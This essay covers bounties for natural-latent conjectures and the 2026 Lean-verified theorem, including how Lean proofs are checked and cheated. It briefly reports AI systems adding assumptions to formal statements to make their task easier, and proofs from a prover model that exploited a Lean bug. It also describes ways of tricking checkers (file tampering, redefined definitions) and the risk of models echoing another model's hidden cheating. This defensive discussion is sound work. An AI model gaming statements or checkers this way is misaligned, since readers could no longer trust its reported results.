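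### The April 2025 offer

In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell asked for a proof that a stochastic natural latent with errors of at most ε guarantees a deterministic one with errors of roughly ε. A bound of 2ε or 3ε would do, and they would use their own judgement about anything much larger. The bound had to hold for large ε as well as small, and go to zero as ε did. They wanted a proof about as rigorous as their own posts. They might pay part of the money for a counterexample, depending on how thoroughly it ruled out similar results.

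The vaguest word in the offer was "roughly", as a commenter's attempt to refute the conjecture showed. Let A and B be two corrupted copies of a hidden fair bit. Each copy is flipped 90% of the time, and the flips are correlated, so that both happen 85% of the time and neither happens 5% of the time. The hidden bit is a fairly good stochastic latent. The commenter first compared it with simple deterministic latents such as a copy of A, then found a better one, "A and B", which is 1 only if both bits are 1. The errors in bits are as follows (own arithmetic):

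| Latent | Largest error | Total of the three errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden bit (stochastic) | 0.091 | 0.271 |
| Copy of A | 0.472 | 0.472 |
| "A and B" | 0.236 | 0.479 |

The copy of A is 5.2 times as bad as the hidden bit when measured by the largest error, and "A and B" is 2.6 times as bad. The ratios are 1.7 and 1.8 when measured by the total error. Wentworth and Lorell had worded the offer in terms of the largest error, while Alfred and Jeremy later searched using totals. The commenter also wrote that it seemed easy to find distributions where the largest-error ratio stays above 5 even with the better latents included. If so, and if no other latent does better, nobody could have proved the 3ε bound in the offer, even though the conjecture was true with a larger constant. A factor of 1.82 on the total is compatible with a factor of up to 5.5 on the largest error.

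A clearer offer would have defined one error measure and promised payment for a proof with any finite constant, and more for a small one. The proof that Lorell published in August 2026 started with a constant of 1,771. An outsider who had submitted that proof would have had to rely on the authors to interpret "roughly" generously.

The authors' role as judges caused another difficulty. Contestants have good reason to follow a hint from the person who decides whether to pay them, so a wrong hint can send several people away from the right approach. One author told a contestant that a deterministic function of the observed variables probably wouldn't work as the new latent, because it makes some conditional probabilities exactly zero, which would make the KL divergences infinite. The contestant correctly replied that the zeros should cancel. A KL divergence is infinite only if an outcome is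 impossible under the approximating distribution but possible under the true one, and these outcomes are impossible under both. The author later agreed that the advice had been wrong.

Wentworth and Lorell closed the $500 bounty with their own proof and said they would accept the money as a bonus. After the proof failed, they withdrew that claim with a "nevermind" but didn't say whether outsiders could compete for the money again. Their notice on the May offer still says the earlier bounty has been claimed. A search found no record of a payment to anyone, either then or after the new proof in August 2026.

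### The May 2025 offer

*$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* concerns redunds in a looser sense than the one used so far. Here a redund is any variable Γ for which I(Γ;X|Y) and I(Γ;Y|X) are both at most ε, so it may contain noise. Wentworth and Lorell asked whether any two variables X and Y have a maximal redund Ω, which has to meet three conditions:

- Ω is itself a redund.
- Once one knows Ω, no other redund gives more than a little further information about X and Y.
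- X and Y together leave almost no uncertainty about Ω.

The errors in all three conditions were supposed to be small multiples of ε, such as 2ε or 3ε. The second $500 was offered because a good enough answer would also have settled the April problem. The reward might be split among people who posted important intermediate steps, which gave contestants a reason to share unfinished work.

When ε is zero, a maximal redund always exists. If you draw a dot for every value of X and every value of Y, and connect two dots when the values can occur together, the maximal redund is the connected cluster that contains the observed pair. In the previous section's three-value example, where X is 0 exactly when Y is, there are two clusters, and the maximal redund records whether X is 0. A commenter recognized the problem as a generalization of Gács–Körner common information, from information theory, and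 doubted it would be easy to solve. The exact construction is fragile, because if X = 0 and Y = 1 can occur together even once in a trillion times, the clusters merge and the maximal redund becomes a constant.

The approximate conjecture is false. The same commenter sketched a counterexample in which X consists of n fair bits and Y is a copy of X with each bit flipped independently with a small probability p. Each bit of X is a redund, with an error equal to the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. A maximal redund has to contain nearly all the information in each of these bits, so its error should grow with n, while ε stays the same. The commenter hadn't shown that the error grows, and left this step at low priority because they expected it to be annoying to prove and the result not to be very exciting.

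The missing step is short (own derivation). Choose p small enough that the permitted error is below half a bit.

1. Each bit of X and its copy in Y form a pair, and the pairs are independent. The redundancy error of Ω for all of X and Y is therefore at least the sum of its errors for the separate pairs. If the total stays below a fixed limit while n grows, both of its redundancy errors must be close to zero for at least one pair.
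2. For that pair, changing the bit of X while the bit of Y stays the same hardly changes the distribution of Ω, and changing the bit of Y hardly changes it either. All four combinations of the two bits are possible, so Ω has nearly the same distribution whether the bit of X is 0 or 1.
3. Ω therefore gives almost no information about that bit of X. But a maximal redund may leave at most half a bit of uncertainty about it, which is a contradiction.

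This rules out every bound that depends only on ε and goes to zero as ε does, including bounds much weaker than 3ε. A bound that also depends on the number of values X and Y can take might still hold.

Another commenter later posted a different counterexample, with a preprint and code, and asked Wentworth and Lorell to consider it for the reward. X is again a string of n fair bits. Y is a copy of X that is erased with probability ε. Each bit is a redund with error ε, so Ω must nearly determine each bit. If Ω drops the bits when Y is erased, someone who knows X can detect the erasure from Ω, which adds an error of about ε log₂(1/ε). This exceeds any fixed multiple of ε once ε is small enough. If Ω keeps the bits, someone who sees only an erased Y is missing n bits, which makes the error about nε.

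This argument is also correct (own derivation). Six bits and an erasure probability of one in a trillion are enough for a factor of 3. But the argument alone would not have ruled out a weaker theorem, because Y itself meets the conditions with an error of at most the entropy of the erasure, which is about 21ε when ε is one in a million. The noisy bits do rule out such a theorem, so the unfinished sketch was the stronger counterexample.

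A search found no ruling from Wentworth and Lorell on either counterexample and no record of payment. The April conjecture is unaffected. It is weaker than the May conjecture because it requires a deterministic latent only for variables that already have a good stochastic natural latent. Any later result that depends on the May conjecture is unproved.

### The ALTER prize and other offers

In September 2022 ALTER, an Israeli organization, offered $50,000 for the best substantial contribution to Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, the research program to which infra-Bayesianism belongs. The deadline was 1 October 2023. Eligible topics included infra-Bayesian logic and learning in environments with irreversible mistakes. An entry had to contain either a new theorem that was difficult to prove or an unexpected new definition with several natural properties. The announcement's examples of sufficient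 work were two sets of theorems and two definitions, one of them from the original infra-Bayesian posts.

Kosoy would choose three finalists, and a panel would score each one. Each judge could give up to 4 points, for a maximum total of 16, which implies four judges. An entry needed at least 12 points to win. ALTER barred its staff, its board, anyone it supported, the judges, and the judges' partners and close relatives from entering. These rules separated the contestants from the judges much better than the natural latents bounties did, although Kosoy, who would choose the finalists, is ALTER's director of AI research.

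The judges received one entry and found it insufficient, so nobody won. Contestants had more than a year to enter, which one reader praised because other contests often closed before people heard of them. Another reader was excited by the prize but felt far from good enough to contribute. According to the terms, ALTER's main reason for the prize was to hire researchers who could work with little guidance. ALTER promised contestants no mentoring, though Kosoy and Appel often answered technical questions on a Discord server.

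For comparison, Mowshowitz and Slepnev received entries from 12 people in the third round of their AI Alignment Prize in 2018. The round paid $10,000 in total, including a $7,500 first prize to Kosoy for her account of the agenda. ALTER later offered five times that round's total for work within the agenda and received one entry. The obvious difference is that the earlier prize accepted a much wider range of writing, while ALTER required original mathematics in a theory that few people knew.

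The ALTER prize could not have been much of a test of the existing theorems, because to win it, someone who found a mistake in one of the 2020 proofs would have had to present it as a new theorem that was difficult to prove. The flag example that refutes the resampling theorem is short enough to check by hand, and an equally simple refutation of an infra-Bayesian theorem might have earned nothing.

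I found no comparable prize for finite factored sets. LessWrong's *Bounties & Prizes (active)* had none in May 2025, though it included the April natural latents offer and a few other mathematical ones, such as a $500 problem on channel capacity that Wentworth had posted in 2023. The list covers only open offers on one forum, so there may have been a prize elsewhere. A prize for finding an error in Garrabrant's fundamental theorem, or for a machine-checked proof of it, would be easy to specify because the theorem is exact and has no constant to dispute.

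### Whether the money works

These sums are tiny as wages. Wentworth and Lorell spent most of four months on the April problem before they posted their failed proof. If that took them 1,000 hours in total, $500 works out to 50 cents an hour. A professional information theorist who could get paid consulting work would not do this for the money.

A small bounty can still attract people if the problem is presented well. In the comments on the May offer, one reader said they were tempted to try because the problem called for a single theorem, required only probability and information theory they already knew, and seemed to have been worked on by fewer than ten people, none of them for long, so a stranger could plausibly succeed. The reader also asked how hard the authors had tried, then listed reasons the authors might not want to answer, such as discouraging people or steering them towards approaches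 that had already failed. I think an author should usually answer. A newcomer deciding whether to give up a weekend needs to know whether people have spent an afternoon or four months on the problem without solving it, and the author can put failed approaches in a separate list marked as optional reading.

Gillen and Harwood came to the flawed proof because they had meant to try for the April reward, which is the best evidence that a bounty can work. But they also wanted experience with the proofs, and the Advanced Research + Invention Agency, a British funder, paid for Harwood's part of the work. Grants like that pay for time whether or not the work succeeds, which suits proof-checking because most careful readings find nothing dramatic. They also attract far more applicants. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, received over 800 applications for the first round of its Alignment Project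 and funded 60, in fields that included mathematics and learning theory. The project's subject was much wider than any of the three formalisms, so the number of applications doesn't show how many people would check these proofs, but some of the applicants probably could.

Neither natural latents bounty would have covered what Gillen and Harwood found. The April offer allowed some payment for a counterexample to the conjecture, but their counterexample refuted a lemma in a proof of it. The authors thanked them in the comments on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* and did not mention a reward. A $500 reward for an error in the proof would have come to $25 an hour for the 20 hours they took to find one, and less if the time they spent confirming it is included.

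A bounty for errors also gives people a reason to keep checking, whereas someone who hopes to be paid for a proof wants each step to be right and may stop when it looks convincing. It gives them less reason to blame the computer when it finds a violation. A counterexample is easier to judge than a proof, too, because eight probabilities and a calculation that anyone can repeat can refute a false inequality. Mathematics has much larger bounties for errors, including $1 million for a flaw in Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture.

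The terms of the offer have to define what counts as an error, because nearly every long proof contains a few. Kosoy's undefined symbol in a refereed paper and Lorell's R in place of S are slips that a reader can correct on sight. Gelb's limit that may not exist is a gap that takes a paragraph to close. The square-root expansion in the resampling proof is a false step that invalidated the theorem. A sensible scale might be $20 for a slip, $100 for a gap and the full amount for a false step that invalidates the theorem, with someone other than the author deciding borderline cases.

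An author who offers money for a proof could also keep the offer open for a few months after accepting one, and pay the error reward from the same fund if somebody finds a flaw in the proof. Gillen and Harwood reported the flaw about eight weeks after the April offer closed, according to the dates in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, so keeping the offer open for three more months would have covered their report.

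If nobody claims a $500 error bounty, twenty people may have worked through the proof and found nothing, or nobody may have opened it. To show who checked it, the organizer can pay a small fixed fee for a written report on each part of the proof, whether or not the reader finds an error. The report should include the reader's own version of the hardest step, not just a statement that everything looked fine.

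## Having a computer verify the proof

On 11 August 2026, Lorell announced that the theorem he and Wentworth had lost ten months earlier was true, and that Lean had verified a proof of it. He published the proof only as Lean code and admitted that he hadn't gone through its internals very carefully. Nobody has reported reading it as closely as Gillen and Harwood read the old one. The case for the new proof depends on how Lean checks proofs and on what other people did with the code.

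### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean file contains definitions, statements and proofs. The example below uses the four worlds from the account of finite factored sets, written as two binary digits. There, computing the second digit took both the first digit and parity. This theorem confirms that those two are enough:

```lean
def parity (a b : Bool) : Bool := a != b

theorem second_digit (a b : Bool) :
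    (a != parity a b) = b := by
  cases a <;> cases b <;> rfl
```

- The first line is a definition. `Bool` is a type with two values, true and false, which stand here for the digits 1 and 0. `parity` takes two of them and returns true if they differ.
- The line that begins with `theorem` gives the theorem a name and introduces `a` and `b` as arbitrary digits, so the claim covers all four worlds.
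- The next line is the claim itself: comparing the first digit with the parity gives back the second digit. Together with the definition of `parity`, these two lines (up to `:=`) are the formal statement.
- The word `by` introduces instructions for building a proof. The last line splits the problem into two cases for `a` and two for `b`, then has Lean compute both sides in each case and confirm that they match.

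If someone changed the claim to end in `= a`, Lean would reject the file, because the left side is false when `a` is true and `b` is false.

Lean runs the instructions after `by` to produce a proof term, an expression with every inference written out. In Lean's logic, a statement is a type, and a proof of it is an object of that type. For example, a proof that "P and Q" implies Q is a function that takes a pair of proofs, one of P and one of Q, and returns the second. Checking a proof therefore means checking that the proof term has the type corresponding to the statement, which is a mechanical task.

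The kernel does this last check. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture, puts its size at a couple of thousand lines of code. The programs that run the recipes are much larger and contain bugs, and a language model that writes recipes is even less reliable. If the kernel is correct, these errors can't get an invalid proof accepted, because a bad recipe produces either no proof term or one that the kernel rejects. People can therefore use language models to look for proofs, which are hard to find but easy to check once finished.

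Two further things need checking. The first is the placeholder `sorry`, which a person can write wherever a proof is missing. Lean accepts it with a warning, so that people can plan a long proof and fill in the gaps later, but `sorry` will "prove" any statement whatever. The second is axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems, and a leftover `sorry` appears in the list as an extra axiom. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three:

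- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: if one groups objects by some equivalence, equivalent objects become the same object.
- `Classical.choice`: one can pick an element of any type that has at least one.

A proof that uses any other axiom may still be useful, but someone has to decide whether to believe the axiom. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) estimated that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

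Niels Voss listed earlier failures in the same discussion. Some of the proofs published with DeepSeek-Prover V2, a language model trained to write Lean, were wrong because they exploited a bug that made an old version of Lean fill a gap with `sorry` without warning. An axiom listing would have exposed them. In 2023 Jannis Limperg got a proof of a false statement past the axiom listing by writing a file that tampered with Lean while Lean was processing it. In May 2025 Mario Carneiro found an error in the kernel, which Lean's developers have since fixed. These failures explain why a careful checker does more than compile the file and look for errors, though they are no reason to expect a false theorem from a cooperative author.

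### The August 2026 theorem

Lorell had spent about a month trying out ways to use language models for research, in particular to write statements and proofs in Lean. The theorem that came out of it compares two totals. For any two variables X and Y with finitely many values, there is a function Γ of X and Y such that every latent Λ satisfies

I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y) ≤ C · [I(X;Y|Λ) + I(Λ;Y|X) + I(Λ;X|Y)].

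The left side is the total error of Γ under the deterministic conditions, and the bracket on the right is the total error of Λ under the stochastic ones. C is the same for every distribution, however many values X and Y can take. Lorell's proof, which he called "not suitable for even impolite human company", gave C = 1771. He did not try to explain where the number comes from.

It is tempting to set 1771 beside the 9 in the failed proof, but the two numbers multiply different things. The proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* was meant to bound the deterministic latent's errors one by one, two at 9ε and the third at zero. Lorell's new theorem bounds a sum by a sum. To compare them, one has to convert (own arithmetic):

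| Guarantee, if each stochastic error is at most ε | 2025 claim | 2026 theorem, C = 1771 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest deterministic error | 9ε | 5,313ε |
| Total deterministic error | 18ε | 5,313ε |

The 5,313 comes from adding three errors of ε and multiplying by 1,771. If only one of the stochastic errors is ε and the others are zero, the new bound drops to 1,771ε, while the 2025 bound would not have changed. The verified guarantee was therefore somewhere between 100 and 600 times weaker than the one that failed, depending on the case. Lorell nevertheless considers the new form stronger than the one he had aimed for. It also covers every finite distribution, while the 2025 proof needed every combination of values to have a positive probability.

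With a constant this large, the theorem gives no information about most small examples. The hidden bit in the first section's table has a total stochastic error of 0.342 bits, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most 606 bits, but a copy of X has an error of only 0.469 bits. For any two binary variables, either a constant or a copy of X has a total error of at most half a bit, so the bound is informative only if the total stochastic error is below 0.5/1771, or about 0.0003 bits (own arithmetic). This threshold grows with the amount of information in the variables, and can be as high as 0.28 bits for two strings of 1,000 bits.

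Even so, because C is finite, the deterministic errors go to zero in proportion to the stochastic errors. This restores the assurance that Wentworth and Lorell had to withdraw from their September 2025 paper, though with a much larger constant than they had claimed.

The theorem doesn't identify the deterministic latent. When the variables have few possible values, one can search for it by trying every possibility. Two binary variables have four combinations of values, which a function can group in 15 ways. Two three-valued variables allow 21,147 groupings, and two four-valued variables allow more than 10 billion (own arithmetic), so this quickly becomes impractical. Lorell listed a constructive proof, which would show how to build Γ, among the things he wanted next.

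People usually understand a formally verified proof better than this. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* describes how Terence Tao, Yaël Dillies and Bhavik Mehta formalized a proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture in about three weeks in 2023. Tao and three colleagues had already published that proof in prose, so mathematicians could read it for its ideas and use Lean for assurance that it was correct. With Lorell's theorem they got only the assurance. One commenter asked whether the problem was so "cursed" because the conjecture itself was unnatural or because some intermediate theory was missing that would allow a short proof. Lorell had no idea, but hoped to find out from a simpler proof.

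### Lowering the constant

Other people began improving on 1771 soon after the announcement. A commenter using Anthropic's model Claude Fable lowered the bound to 698 and submitted the Lean code to Lorell's repository as a pull request (a proposed change that the owner can inspect before accepting). Later work lowered it to 517 and then to 96, again with Lean code submitted to the repository. The constant has since gone below 7. Another commenter opened a prediction market on how low it would be by the end of September 2026, with two extra weeks allowed for verifying proofs.

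The constant 698 shows why one should look up the exact theorem before quoting such a number. In that pull request, the bound with 698 applied to an internal quantity that the code calls T. The general theorems that another file would import still had the old constant, 1771. Both bounds were valid, but someone who imported the main theorem would have got the weaker one.

With C = 7, if a latent's three errors are each at most ε, the verified theorem guarantees a total deterministic error of at most 21ε. The failed proof would have given a slightly lower bound of 18ε. The gap is wider for the largest single error, which the verified theorem bounds by 21ε and the failed proof would have bounded by 9ε. For two binary variables, the verified bound is informative only when the stochastic total is below about 0.07 bits (own arithmetic).

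A separate result gives a factor of 2 when X and Y are both binary. The largest ratio Gillen and Harwood found in their numerical search was about 1.82.

C must be at least as large as every ratio that occurs, so each example sets a lower bound on it. Lorell reported that his numerical tests repeatedly gave about 1.838, close to what Gillen and Harwood had found, and he suspected that this was the true constant. A commenter doubted it. The GitHub user satchlj then posted a repository with a lower bound of 1.948, and a later calculation raised the bound above 2. The true value is therefore between 2 and 7.

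That last calculation uses interval arithmetic and didn't need Lean. A lower bound is much easier to establish than an upper bound, because it takes only one distribution, one good stochastic latent for it, and the errors of the finitely many deterministic latents. An upper bound has to hold for every distribution and every latent, and no computer can check them all case by case. Without Lean, one has to trust the interval library and the program that lists the groupings, but anyone can write a second program and compare the results.

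If the factor of 2 for binary variables and the example that exceeds 2 refer to the same totals, the example must involve a variable with at least three values. Gillen and Harwood had seen no sign of this in their less reliable search among three-valued variables.

When a commenter asked whether C = 500 would be materially better than C = 1771, the reply was that we would learn much more about the structure of the problem from a nearly tight bound. If the true constant is 2, a proof for 500 probably relies on mechanisms that have little to do with why the theorem is true. I find this a persuasive reason to keep looking for a smaller C, although every reduction helps someone who only wants to apply the theorem.

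There is also a Lean proof of the theorem for any number of observed variables, not just two, which satchlj produced with help mainly from OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Its bound depends on the number of variables. With three or more variables, the redundancy condition can take several forms. A weak natural latent can be estimated from all the variables but one, whichever one is left out, and a strong natural latent can be estimated from any single variable. After posting the first version, satchlj noticed that it covered only weak latents. An update covers weak latents, strong latents and the forms in between.

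Alexis Olson has published a repository and a blueprint for the problem. A blueprint outlines a proof in ordinary mathematical language, divides it into lemmas, links each lemma to the Lean code, and includes a graph of which lemmas depend on which. Most Lean projects make their blueprints with a tool that Patrick Massot wrote. The blueprint is the natural place for a mathematician to start, because this proof began as code that nobody wanted to read.

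### What outsiders checked

Even after the kernel has accepted a proof, the theorem in the file may not be the one people care about, or someone may have used a trick to get the kernel to accept it. Several people looked into both possibilities after Lorell's announcement.

One commenter read the main statement and the definitions it depends on, and thought they expressed the theorem correctly. The commenter added that, if so, one only needs to trust Lean's kernel. Checking the statement and definitions is far less work than reading the proof, and someone who knows some Lean and some information theory can repeat the check.

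Another person had written a formal statement of the same conjecture without AI before Lorell's announcement. Afterward, they proved their own version by adding a small amount of "glue code" to Lorell's files. This code is itself a proof that Lorell's theorem, with his definitions, implies the other statement, with its separately written definitions, and the kernel checks it like any other proof. If Lorell's file had defined mutual information wrongly, in a way that made the theorem easy, the glue code would have had to derive the correct statement from an incorrect one, and would almost certainly have failed. A mistake could get through only if both people had made it independently.

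I think this is the best of the outside checks, because the statement was fixed before there was a proof to fit it to. The kernel checks the result, so nobody has to trust the model or the person who wrote the glue.

The same person also ran the solution through a program called comparator, which is built for cases where the author of a proof might be careless or dishonest. As the documentation of Lean's *Comparator* explains, the checker supplies a challenge file, which states the theorem and has `sorry` where the proof should be. The other party supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a real proof. Comparator then works through these steps:

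1. It builds each file inside a sandbox, so that code in the solution can't alter the challenge or the checking program.
2. It exports the finished definitions and proofs from each file.
3. It confirms that the theorem is the same in both files, along with every definition that the statement uses.
4. It confirms that the proof uses only the axioms on a list that the checker has approved, normally the three standard ones.
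5. It runs everything in the solution through the kernel again, from the beginning.

The third step prevents the most obvious cheat, which is to keep a theorem's wording but change a definition it uses. If a solution redefined entropy as zero, its theorem would look the same and be trivial to prove, but comparator would report a mismatch. The first and fifth steps deal with tricks like Limperg's, where a file interferes with the software checking it.

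Comparator's guarantee holds only if the person checking the proof controls the challenge file and everything it imports, and has not compiled the solution beforehand, since that might have altered the challenge. The sandbox must also work, and the kernel must be correct. To guard against kernel errors, the person can turn on a second kernel, nanoda, and the proof then has to pass both. A false theorem would get through only if both kernels had errors that the same proof could exploit. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test of proof checkers, runs each one on valid and invalid proofs and ranks them first by how many invalid proofs they wrongly accept.

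Comparator is still new. Rute (2025), in *Does anyone use Comparator?*, credits it to Henrik Böving at the Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean. In December 2025, Rute described it as a beta version at best. It has been used more since then, because Lean's public leaderboard for AI-written proofs automatically checks every submission with it.

For the third outside check, a commenter had Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, download a fresh copy of the version with 698 and compile it from scratch. All 8,734 build jobs succeeded, a test for leftover `sorry`s found none, and the axiom listing showed only the three standard axioms. GitHub had not displayed any automatic test results for the pull request, so it was useful to confirm that the code compiled on a machine other than its author's. The rebuild also revealed the two different constants.

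A language model ran the commands and wrote the report, so this is weaker evidence than if the commenter had watched the output. But the test is easy to repeat. It is best to use the versions of Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, that the project specifies, because both change quickly and old proofs often stop compiling under new versions.

The handwritten statement and comparator run cover Lorell's original theorem, with C = 1771, and the clean rebuild covers the version with C = 698. Neither automatically extends to a later constant, but extending them should be easy, since the handwritten statement can serve as a challenge file for any new proof with one number changed.

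### Language models as readers

People also used language models more loosely, asking them to read a proof and say whether it was right. One commenter had a team of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus models look for exploits in Lorell's files and compare the statement with the intended theorem. The models reported no problem, and the commenter concluded that the proof was probably real, adding as a joke that the AIs might all be conspiring. Somebody replied seriously that models can make the same mistake without conspiring. A model that reads another model's text may start to reason in the same way, and if the first was cheating and hiding it, the second may go along with it. There is no sign that this happened here, but the possibility is a good reason not to count the opinions of several similar models as independent checks.

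One researcher tried to do what Lorell did, prompting Fable for about two weeks while working on other things. Fable produced a purported proof of a similar result, also with a large constant. The researcher didn't trust it and pushed for a Lean version, but gave up after another week of "only a couple more sessions to go". By then Fable had found and fixed flaws in its argument dozens of times, and it was no longer clear how much of the proof was real.

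That argument may have been close to correct. Lorell and this researcher each got a purported proof with a large constant from a model, and neither could judge it by reading. Lorell's proof compiled in Lean, but the researcher had no finished Lean file, only a long series of claims and retractions, and couldn't tell whether the latest retraction would be the last.

A model did much better with a shorter task. The commenter who was working on the extension to more variables disliked that Lorell's theorem adds the three errors together. They wanted a stronger version in which, for every stochastic latent, there is a deterministic latent with no more mediation error and with redundancy errors at most a constant factor larger. Another commenter posted an argument from Claude Opus 5 that this stronger version is false.

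The counterexample uses the two bits from the first section. X is a fair bit, and Y equals X except with probability 0.1. The stochastic latent V tosses a weighted coin that has nothing to do with X or Y. It shows X with probability 0.01, and otherwise shows a blank. The errors, in bits, are as follows (own arithmetic):

| Latent | Mediation error | Sum of redundancy errors |
|---|---|---|
| V | 0.526 | 0.0047 |
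| Constant | 0.531 | 0 |
| Copy of X | 0 | 0.469 |

The constant latent is just over the limit of 0.526, so it doesn't qualify. The redundancy errors of every other deterministic latent total at least 0.469 bits. To see this, arrange the four combinations of X and Y in a square so that neighbours share either their value of X or their value of Y. A function that isn't constant must change value at least twice on a walk around the square, because it has to return to its starting value, so it separates at least two pairs of neighbours. Each separated pair adds 0.469/2 bits to the total, because knowing the value the pair shares leaves uncertainty about the function.

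The best deterministic latent that qualifies is therefore 100 times worse than V on redundancy. If V shows X with probability λ, the factor is 1/λ, which has no upper limit. The stronger version is false, and the commenter who proposed it agreed.

V is a mixture of two deterministic latents, a copy of X 1% of the time and a constant the rest of the time, and its errors are the corresponding averages. A deterministic latent can't average in this way, so requiring one to have no more mediation error than V can narrowly exclude the constant and leave only much worse options. Allowing an extra 0.006 bits of mediation error is enough to readmit the constant, which has no redundancy error. The counterexample doesn't contradict Lorell's theorem, in which a small reduction in one error can't outweigh a large increase in another.

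The model then suggested a version that might survive, which multiplies the mediation error by a weight w before adding the errors. It called this a strengthening of the case w = 1 that Lorell had proved. That is only partly right, because for any fixed weight the new version already follows from Lorell's theorem, with the constant multiplied by w or 1/w, whichever is larger (own derivation). The open question is whether a single constant works for all weights.

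It matters little that a model wrote the counterexample, because a reader can check the whole argument by hand in a few minutes. A reader could not check three weeks of output from Fable that way.

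## Confirming that the formal statement is the intended one

Lean's kernel certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to check that the statement matches the claim in prose. This is usually easier than checking the proof, as Miranda argues in *Asking the Right Question* (2026) with the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement fits on a line but whose proof few people could audit. Miranda also warns that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof at all.

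Even one line can go wrong. A beginner might write Fermat's Last Theorem like this:

```lean
theorem fermat (x y z n : ℕ) (hn : 2 < n) :
    x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n := by sorry
```

Lean accepts this version of Fermat's Last Theorem as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 1³ = 1³. This mistake does little harm, since a false statement has no proof for the kernel to certify. A mistake that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous. Adding the assumption that z is smaller than x makes the statement true but trivial, because xⁿ alone is larger than zⁿ. The kernel would certify its proof, and someone who saw only the name `fermat` might think the kernel had checked a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

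Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated using only addition and powers, but a theorem about natural latents or infradistributions also depends on definitions created for that research, and each of them could contain a mistake.

### A checklist for formal statements

1. Print the exact theorem that other people will import.
2. Read every definition it uses, including the library's conventions.
3. Look for assumptions that the prose doesn't make, and check the order of "for every" and "there exists".
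4. Test the definitions on small cases with known answers.
5. Have a second person write the statement without seeing the first version.

A single Lean command, `#check`, prints a theorem's statement. Running it on the exported theorems in the pull request that lowered the constant C to 698 would have shown that they still had 1771. A checker can also catch such a mismatch by writing the advertised statement in a new file and trying to prove it in one line from the exported theorem. Lean rejects that line if the new file has 698 and the theorem has 1771.

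Definitions need slower reading because of a convention that surprises newcomers. A function in Lean has to return a value for every input of the right type, so library authors fill the undefined cases with a default:

```lean
example : (2 : ℕ) - 3 = 0 := by norm_num
example : (1 : ℝ) / 0 = 0 := by simp
example : Real.log 0 = 0 := by simp
```

Degenne (2025), in *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library*, calls this a standard trick. It saves people from carrying conditions through every expression, and the conditions reappear in the lemmas, so Mathlib's theorems are correct. But someone who writes a new definition can easily make a mistake. If P is a fair coin and Q is a coin that always lands heads, D(P‖Q) is infinite, because tails is possible under P and impossible under Q. If one copies the formula Σ P log₂(P/Q) into Lean with real numbers, heads contributes 0.5 × log₂ 0.5 = −0.5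 bits and tails contributes nothing, because Lean defines both 0.5/0 and the logarithm of 0 as 0. Q is a terrible approximation of P, but its computed error would be negative and would pass any test of the form "at most ε". Mathlib's own KL divergence returns infinity here, but converting that infinity to a real number gives 0.

Mutual information avoids the problem because it compares a joint distribution with the product of its marginals, which never rules out a combination that occurs.

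Subtraction of natural numbers causes similar trouble. The AI agents in *AIProver* (2026), a system for translating research mathematics into Lean, must first decide whether a statement concerns natural numbers, integers, fractions or real numbers. According to their instructions, a statement in the wrong number type can pass Lean's type checks without being faithful.

The person who independently wrote a formal statement of Lorell's theorem reported seeing AI systems add assumptions to make their job easier. Some added assumptions can look like technicalities but exclude relevant cases. Assuming that every combination of X and Y has positive probability would exclude the two strings that share their first half, and every other pair of variables whose exact deterministic natural latent is not constant.

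Assumptions can also contradict each other. Suppose a theorem assumes that X determines Λ, that Λ takes two values, and that every combination of X and Λ has positive probability. No distribution meets all three conditions, so Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion from them. The checker can rule this out by having Lean verify that one concrete distribution satisfies every assumption.

The order of the quantifiers matters too. Lorell's theorem has the form

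∃ C, ∀ distributions, ∃ Γ, ∀ Λ: error(Γ) ≤ C · error(Λ).

If "∃ C" came after "∀ distributions", each distribution could have its own constant, and the constants could grow without limit. The theorem would give no usable bound for a new distribution. But swapping "∃ Γ" and "∀ Λ" is harmless. X and Y have finitely many values, so there are finitely many ways to group them, and the Γ with the lowest error works for every Λ (own derivation).

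### The weak and strong redundancy slip

The Lean proof extending Lorell's theorem to more than two variables covered weak natural latents instead of strong ones, a mistake that small test cases would probably have caught. satchlj looked over the formal statements and definitions and was happy with them before announcing the proof. satchlj then noticed the mistake while answering a commenter who asked whether the theorem used the sum of the KL errors or something else.

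Write X₋ᵢ for all the observed variables except Xᵢ. In symbols, the two redundancy conditions are:

- Weak (all variables but one): I(Λ; Xᵢ | X₋ᵢ) ≤ ε for every i.
- Strong (any one variable): I(Λ; X₋ᵢ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every i.

With two variables, "all but one" and "any one" mean the same thing, so the original theorem doesn't show that there is a choice to make. With three variables, the two conditions differ. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits, let X₃ record whether they differ, and let Λ be the list of all three. Any two of the bits determine the third, so the weak error is zero. One bit alone leaves one bit of uncertainty about the list, so the strong error is 1 bit (own arithmetic). A short lemma stating that Λ fails the strong condition would have been impossible to prove from the weak definition, and the failed attempt would have exposed the mix-up.

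The difference between weak and strong natural latents matters to anyone applying the theorem. If a hundred sensors observe a machine, a weak natural latent can still be determined from the other ninety-nine when any one is lost. A strong one can be determined from any single sensor, which is what two agents need if each sees only a small part of the world.

The person who knew the project best missed the mistake in review, and a stranger's question exposed it. That is a good reason to have a second person write the statement, as happened with Lorell's original theorem. If an attempt to derive one version from the other in Lean fails, the step where it fails often shows how they differ.

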